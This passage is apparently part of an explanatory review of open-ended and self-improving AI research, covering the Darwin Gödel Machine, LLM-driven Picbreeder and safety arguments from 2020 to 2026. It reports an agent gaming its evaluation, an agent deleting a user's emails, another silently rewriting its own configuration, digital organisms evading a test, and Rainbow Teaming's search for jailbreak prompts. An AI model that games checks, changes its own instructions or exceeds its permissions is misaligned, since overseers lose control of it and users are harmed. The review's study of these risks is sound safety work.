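Neither unlimited rewards nor infinitely many actions guarantee this. In an endless row of slot machines with unrelated payouts, an agent has learned about at most T machines after T tries, and picking one of them takes only about log T units of information. The agent may keep finding better machines, but the useful knowledge behind its choices grows more and more slowly.

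Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example is more like an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward. The average amount is −1, so turning on switches at random lowers the reward on average. About one in six switches raises the reward, and the agent can leave on any number of them. It can always do better by finding another good switch, and each one takes more information to find. A version with rewards of only 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so open-endedness doesn't require unlimited rewards either. The theory so far covers only bandits, which are far simpler than the environments OMNI-EPIC generates.

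### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would change its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test and added an archive.

The agents in the archive are programs that use a language model to write and edit code. The language model never changes, but everything around it can, including the instructions, the tools and the order of work. The first agent could only run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes one improvement and edits a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on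 the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in existing Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had learned to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. These changes also raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search had not used, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

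Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, much like the stepping stones in POET. Without the archive, the system always modified its latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress slowed early.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents from different branches learn from each other's records. It chooses parents by multiplying performance by the square root of novelty. It calculates novelty much as novelty search does, but defines an agent's behavior by which test problems it solves. With newer language models and about the same number of agents, this method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

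The original design depends on the fact that modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. Improvement at other tasks, such as writing poetry, doesn't carry over in this way. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the improvements into one program that can edit both. They tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for training a four-legged robot.

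| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Without self-improvement | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

These are median scores from five runs on tasks not used in the search. In both domains, the full system did significantly better than the versions without an archive or self-improvement, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be due to chance. The zeros may exaggerate the differences in paper review. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so its score doesn't measure its language model's knowledge of papers. At least one run without the archive scored well above zero.

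These agents search in an open-ended way, keeping odd and mediocre agents in the archive because they might lead to better ones. But the aim is fixed: a higher score on tasks that people chose, so a perfect score would leave nothing to improve. Both papers acknowledge this limit. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests evolving the tasks along with the agents, as POET did, and *Hyperagents* says that its results don't yet establish unbounded improvement.

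### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred images, had no target score, so it allows a more direct test of whether foundation models can explore for themselves. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt it, replacing the visitors with vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

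In each session, an agent looks at 100 images from the archive and either continues from one or starts afresh. In each of 20 generations, it chooses parents from 15 images, and at the end it publishes one result with a title. Earle and colleagues fixed the number of generations because agents that could choose when to publish did so almost immediately. Other copies of the model rate the published images. Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

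Earle and colleagues compared the results with 9,758 images people published between 2008 and about 2016, and with a version that made its choices at random. "Recognizability" in the table measures how well an archive covers 1,824 kinds of everyday object. The other two columns measure the spread of the images and of their written descriptions.

| Setting | Recognizability | Visual variety | Variety of meaning |
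|---|---|---|---|
| Default: memory of one turn, no noise, one personality | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Memory of ten turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Random choice 25% of the time | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

By default, the agents made more recognizable pictures than random choice did, but the pictures were hardly more varied. The agents kept returning to the same few images and published dozens of near-copies. A little memory helped them detect their own repetition. More memory often made the results worse, and with ten turns of memory, several runs filled up with soda cans seen from above. Making some choices at random added variety, but the images became less sharp as the randomness increased.

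To imitate a crowd, Earle and colleagues gave the same model up to 1,000 different personalities. With only ten, each agent tended to keep to its own taste. One with a taste for terracotta produced many almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000, agents usually had to start from images outside their own taste, and the resulting images were slightly more varied in meaning than those in the human archive.

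That last number is misleading because between 10% and 20% of the images in those archives were busy patterns that didn't depict anything clear, and the model that wrote the descriptions seems to have misinterpreted them. Earle and colleagues still found the human archive more diverse and evocative. People also made bigger changes of subject. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a similar agent lineage passed through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament before reaching a car.

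The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so greater general ability doesn't automatically help. But these experiments changed one thing at a time, and combining noise, limited memory and many personalities might work better.

### Recursive

Some of the field's leading researchers are now trying to turn these ideas into a business. Jeff Clune, Tim Rocktäschel (a co-author of the 2024 definition) and chief executive Richard Socher are among the founders of Recursive Superintelligence. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), the company launched publicly in May 2026 with fewer than 30 staff and a valuation of $4.65 billion. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the lead investors, describes the company's architecture as open-ended and inspired by biological and cultural evolution. The Decoder reported that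 the company plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences.

In a July press release, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would spend $410 million on cloud computing over several years. Socher said in the release that Recursive's automated research system could already "outperform years of human optimization". That comparison makes sense only if people spent those years working toward the same measurable target. Beating them would show that the system searches well, but not that it can find its own problems to work on.

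## Safety arguments about open-ended systems, 2020 to 2026

Several researchers in the field think open-ended systems are harder to keep safe than systems with a fixed objective, because a system that found its own problems would make things nobody had asked for, and some of them could be harmful. With a benchmark, people can at least say in advance what they want a system to get better at.

### Three levels of incentives

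The first detailed version of the argument came from Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They compared open-ended search with directed search, in which a program optimizes a formula that describes the desired result. They distinguished three things that can come apart:

1. **The ideal objective** is what the designer really wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
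2. **The explicit incentives** are what the search program actually rewards.
3. **The agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn for themselves.

In directed search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Even a direct translation can go wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary programs that surprised their makers. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could move across land, so he rewarded average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

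In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions. For example, a designer hoping for intelligence might reward agents only for surviving and reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. They expect open-ended search to be harder to control mainly because the designer's influence is indirect.

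Another anecdote shows how hard it can be to restrain a population that evolves by natural selection. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

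Ofria then varied the inputs, but the organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication, so a mutant could pass the test by luck and replicate faster afterward. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Sims's system had a fixed objective and Ofria's did not, so mistaken incentives are not unique to open-ended search. Both men found a fix, but their systems were small and they knew exactly which behavior they wanted to prevent.

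### What evolution did with people

Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their main example, treating it as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution produced people even though its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, includes neither intelligence nor kindness.

People have desires, such as those for food and sex, that tended to help their ancestors survive and have children, but they don't pursue reproduction directly. When circumstances change, these desires can stop having those effects. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people have sex without having children.

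AI safety researchers usually treat a gap between what a search rewards and what its agents want as a danger. Ecoffet and colleagues think that in human evolution this gap was partly good. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people also used it to question their own desires and to pursue justice, knowledge and art. A society devoted entirely to reproduction would give up much of this as inefficient. The opposite danger is an agent that never questions a bad goal, like the imaginary superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the universe into them. The designer of an open-ended search might therefore want its agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

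The example is weaker as evidence that such departures tend to go well, because people are judging the result by values that the same process gave them. Their approval is therefore unsurprising. Another intelligent species might have departed from reproductive fitness in a direction people would find horrible. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how likely evolution was to produce morals like ours. They note that agents might be more likely to reach the same moral judgments if objective moral truths exist, though philosophers disagree about whether they do.

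Evidence on steering evolution is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and colleagues say they can offer few confident recommendations.

### Keeping people informed

Even a system with well-designed incentives needs someone to check its output. Hughes and colleagues connected this oversight to their 2024 definition of open-endedness, which requires that an observer can learn from past artifacts. If the artifacts become too complicated for people to understand, people can no longer give informed direction, and the system may be unsafe. It also stops being open-ended for them because they can no longer learn from it. Hughes and colleagues concluded that helping people understand new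 artifacts is a basic requirement for making an open-ended system useful as well as safe.

They give the example of an average player watching a Go program train. At some point the program's style becomes so unusual that watching it no longer helps the player improve, although an expert might still learn from it. The program keeps going after the player loses track, and a system that no longer counts as open-ended for people could likewise keep acting in the world.

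Learnability is also weaker than the understanding that oversight requires. Suppose an observer who has seen *t* artifacts predicts a later artifact *T* with an average error of 2*T* − *t*. Seeing more artifacts always reduces the error for a given *T*, and later artifacts are always harder to predict, so the system meets both conditions for open-endedness. But the observer's error for the next artifact keeps growing, from 12 after 10 artifacts to 1,002 after 1,000, even though the system still meets the definition.

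Hughes and colleagues suggest automating interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, or designing systems whose purpose includes teaching people. Automating interpretability is very ambitious because it would have to explain whatever the system might invent. Learning from a system also doesn't reveal all its weaknesses. For example, researchers found strategies that beat strong Go programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

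People who understand the artifacts still need a way to influence what the system produces next. The designer of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can change its reward, but an open-ended search may have no well-defined objective to change. In a field as broad as mathematics, it could end up pursuing obscure theorems. Hughes and colleagues propose using human feedback and having the system alert people to unexpected artifacts that might matter. They consider it an open problem to direct such a search effectively without ending its open-endedness. *OMNI*'s model of interestingness steers a search toward tasks that people would find worthwhile, but those tasks aren't necessarily safe.

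*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly argues that, in systems that extend their own standards of evaluation, the mechanism that would make them open-ended would also make them hard to constrain.

### Does danger follow from the definition?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They try to derive one of the main risks, unpredictability, from the definition by Hughes and colleagues. The novelty condition says that if an observer stops learning at time *t*, there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues assume that a higher loss means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. They conclude that for every *t* and every *T* > *t* there is a later *T*′ such that

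E[P_t(X_T′)] < E[P_t(X_T)],

where P_t(X) is the probability the observer at time *t* gives to artifact X. If the artifacts are scientific discoveries, for example, nobody can tell at the start whether a later one will help people make dangerous biological agents.

The derivation has a technical gap, because a higher average loss doesn't guarantee a lower average probability. With the usual logarithmic loss, −ln P, an observer who always gives one artifact a probability of 0.3 has a loss of about 1.20. If the observer gives another artifact 0.8 half the time and 0.01 the other half, the average loss is higher, at about 2.41, but so is the average probability, at 0.405. Sheth and colleagues could avoid this by using the loss to measure unpredictability, but then their conclusion would just restate the novelty condition.

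A bigger limitation is that the observer has stopped learning. Suppose the average error is *T* − *t* instead of 2*T* − *t*. This system is also open-ended, but someone who has seen every artifact so far always predicts the next one with an average error of 1. Under the definition, then, observers may either keep up with an open-ended system or fall behind. The definition does imply that a forecast made today becomes less useful for later artifacts, which is a good reason to keep observing the system.

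Unpredictable results also need not be harmful. Nobody could predict the next picture on Picbreeder, but the system could only produce pictures. A system's danger depends on what it can make and do, which the novelty condition does not measure. An agent that writes code and acts on the internet could do far more damage than one of POET's walkers, even if the agent's behavior were easier to predict.

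Sheth and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety checks. They assign each artifact a level of harm and have the observer estimate the average harm of future artifacts. An artifact passes if the estimate is at most a threshold ε. Certification fails if one future artifact passes and a later one exceeds the threshold. This supports the sensible warning that testing a system's first hundred agents doesn't establish that the thousandth is safe.

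The formula describes a failure but doesn't show that an open-ended system will fail that way. Both estimates come from the same observer at the same time, so the formula covers only dangers that the observer already expects. It leaves out the more worrying case, in which the observer's estimate is low and the actual harm is high.

Sheth and colleagues define alignment failure in much the same way, as a later artifact departing too far from human values. They acknowledge that this is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", since it also requires some account of those values. They contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting behavior. But knowing the reward can be little help, as Sims's falling creatures show. He knew the reward exactly and still didn't expect the result.

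Finally, Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. This is plausible when people have limited time for review. If they can examine 100 artifacts a day and the system makes 1,000, they must slow it down or let 900 through unchecked. But a better review tool could let them check all 1,000, so the trade-off may not hold once methods improve. The paper asserts that the trade-off is structural but doesn't prove it.

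One example in the safety literature is OpenClaw, an AI agent program that reportedly gained 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. Security lagged behind growth, but the example includes no measure of novelty or comparison with a slower release.

### Evidence from agents that change themselves

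The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite also involve ordinary agents. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its software ran short of working memory and discarded an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. This second failure is closer to the concern about open-endedness because the agent changed the instructions meant to guide it, while the first could happen in a system that never produces anything new.

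Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence that self-modification can weaken safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that summarizes lessons from its past attempts and uses them on new problems. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with the lessons added to its instructions. The language model itself hadn't changed, and nobody had tried to make the agent less safe.

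*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that "adaptation itself becomes a source of safety change". This claim is broader than the one about open-endedness, since an agent can lose its safety training while getting better at a fixed set of tasks. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether their agents met the formal definition of open-endedness.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agents' code, comes closer to the methods of open-endedness research. In a side experiment, one of its agents got a perfect score by gaming the evaluation instead of solving the underlying problem. As precautions, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and let them change only their own Python code. They also monitored those changes and kept a record of every agent's ancestry, so that they could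 trace a problem or return to an earlier version. They hid the code that checked the results because gaming was more common when agents could see it. They were confident that their experiments had never been unsafe, but thought that larger versions could be.

### Using open-ended search to find failures

Open-ended methods may also make AI safer. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used quality diversity to find prompts that lead language models to give harmful answers. Their archive is a grid in which each cell combines a type of harm with a style of request. One language model modifies an archived prompt, and another judges whether the new prompt gets a more harmful answer than the one already in its cell. The archived prompts served as stepping stones to new ones, and a version that ignored the archive did worse.

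More than 90% of the prompts in the final archives worked on every model tested. Samvelyan and colleagues then trained a model further on the method's prompts, which made it more resistant to harmful requests, including those from new rounds of the same search, without reducing its general abilities.

In his thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), Mikayel Samvelyan argues that agents trained on a varied stream of challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks. XLand's results on held-out games are consistent with this.

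Sheth and colleagues accept that this is an important benefit, but reply that the processes that help a system adapt can also cause failures outside the conditions where people tested it. The two positions are compatible. Rainbow Teaming is good evidence that varied search can find weaknesses in an ordinary model and help repair them. But people chose its categories in advance, and the model under test stayed the same during each search, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a target that keeps changing. Sheth and colleagues propose testing an entire open-ended process in this way, but report no experiment.

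### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is to let people choose which artifacts the system builds on. Picbreeder already worked like this, though its purpose wasn't safety. In 2014, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley combined human selection with novelty search and found that the combination made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested studying whether it could also make the results safer. Because human selection takes a lot of time, they proposed training models of human preferences to do some of it. Sheth and colleagues proposed that low-compute automatic monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers.

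Other proposals restrict where the search can go. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping it within a small distance of behavior already known to be safe. Researchers have tested related methods in reinforcement learning, but mostly on fixed tasks. For open-ended search, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a benchmark in which novelty search must find as many new behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. Such restrictions could also cut off stepping stones.

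Sheth and colleagues also propose a complexity budget, which would limit how complicated an artifact can be or how much it can differ from the last one. This could give reviewers time to keep up, but the paper doesn't test the idea, and its effect would depend on how change is measured. In Tierra, flipping a single bit turned a self-sufficient program into a parasite. A limit on changes to the code would have allowed that mutation, and a limit on changes in behavior would require a reliable way to measure them.

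The argument for repeated evaluation has the most direct evidence. Shao and colleagues trained language models that invent and solve their own coding problems. They tested the models every 10 steps for 200 steps and found that safety declined gradually. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents learned from experience in simulated household and web tasks. In tests of the household agents every 20 steps, harmful behavior increased sharply at the start, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in experiments longer than 800 steps.

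These tests detected the problem, but somebody still has to stop the agent or restore an earlier version. Using the tests to decide which agents survive can also select for agents that behave differently during the test, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms.
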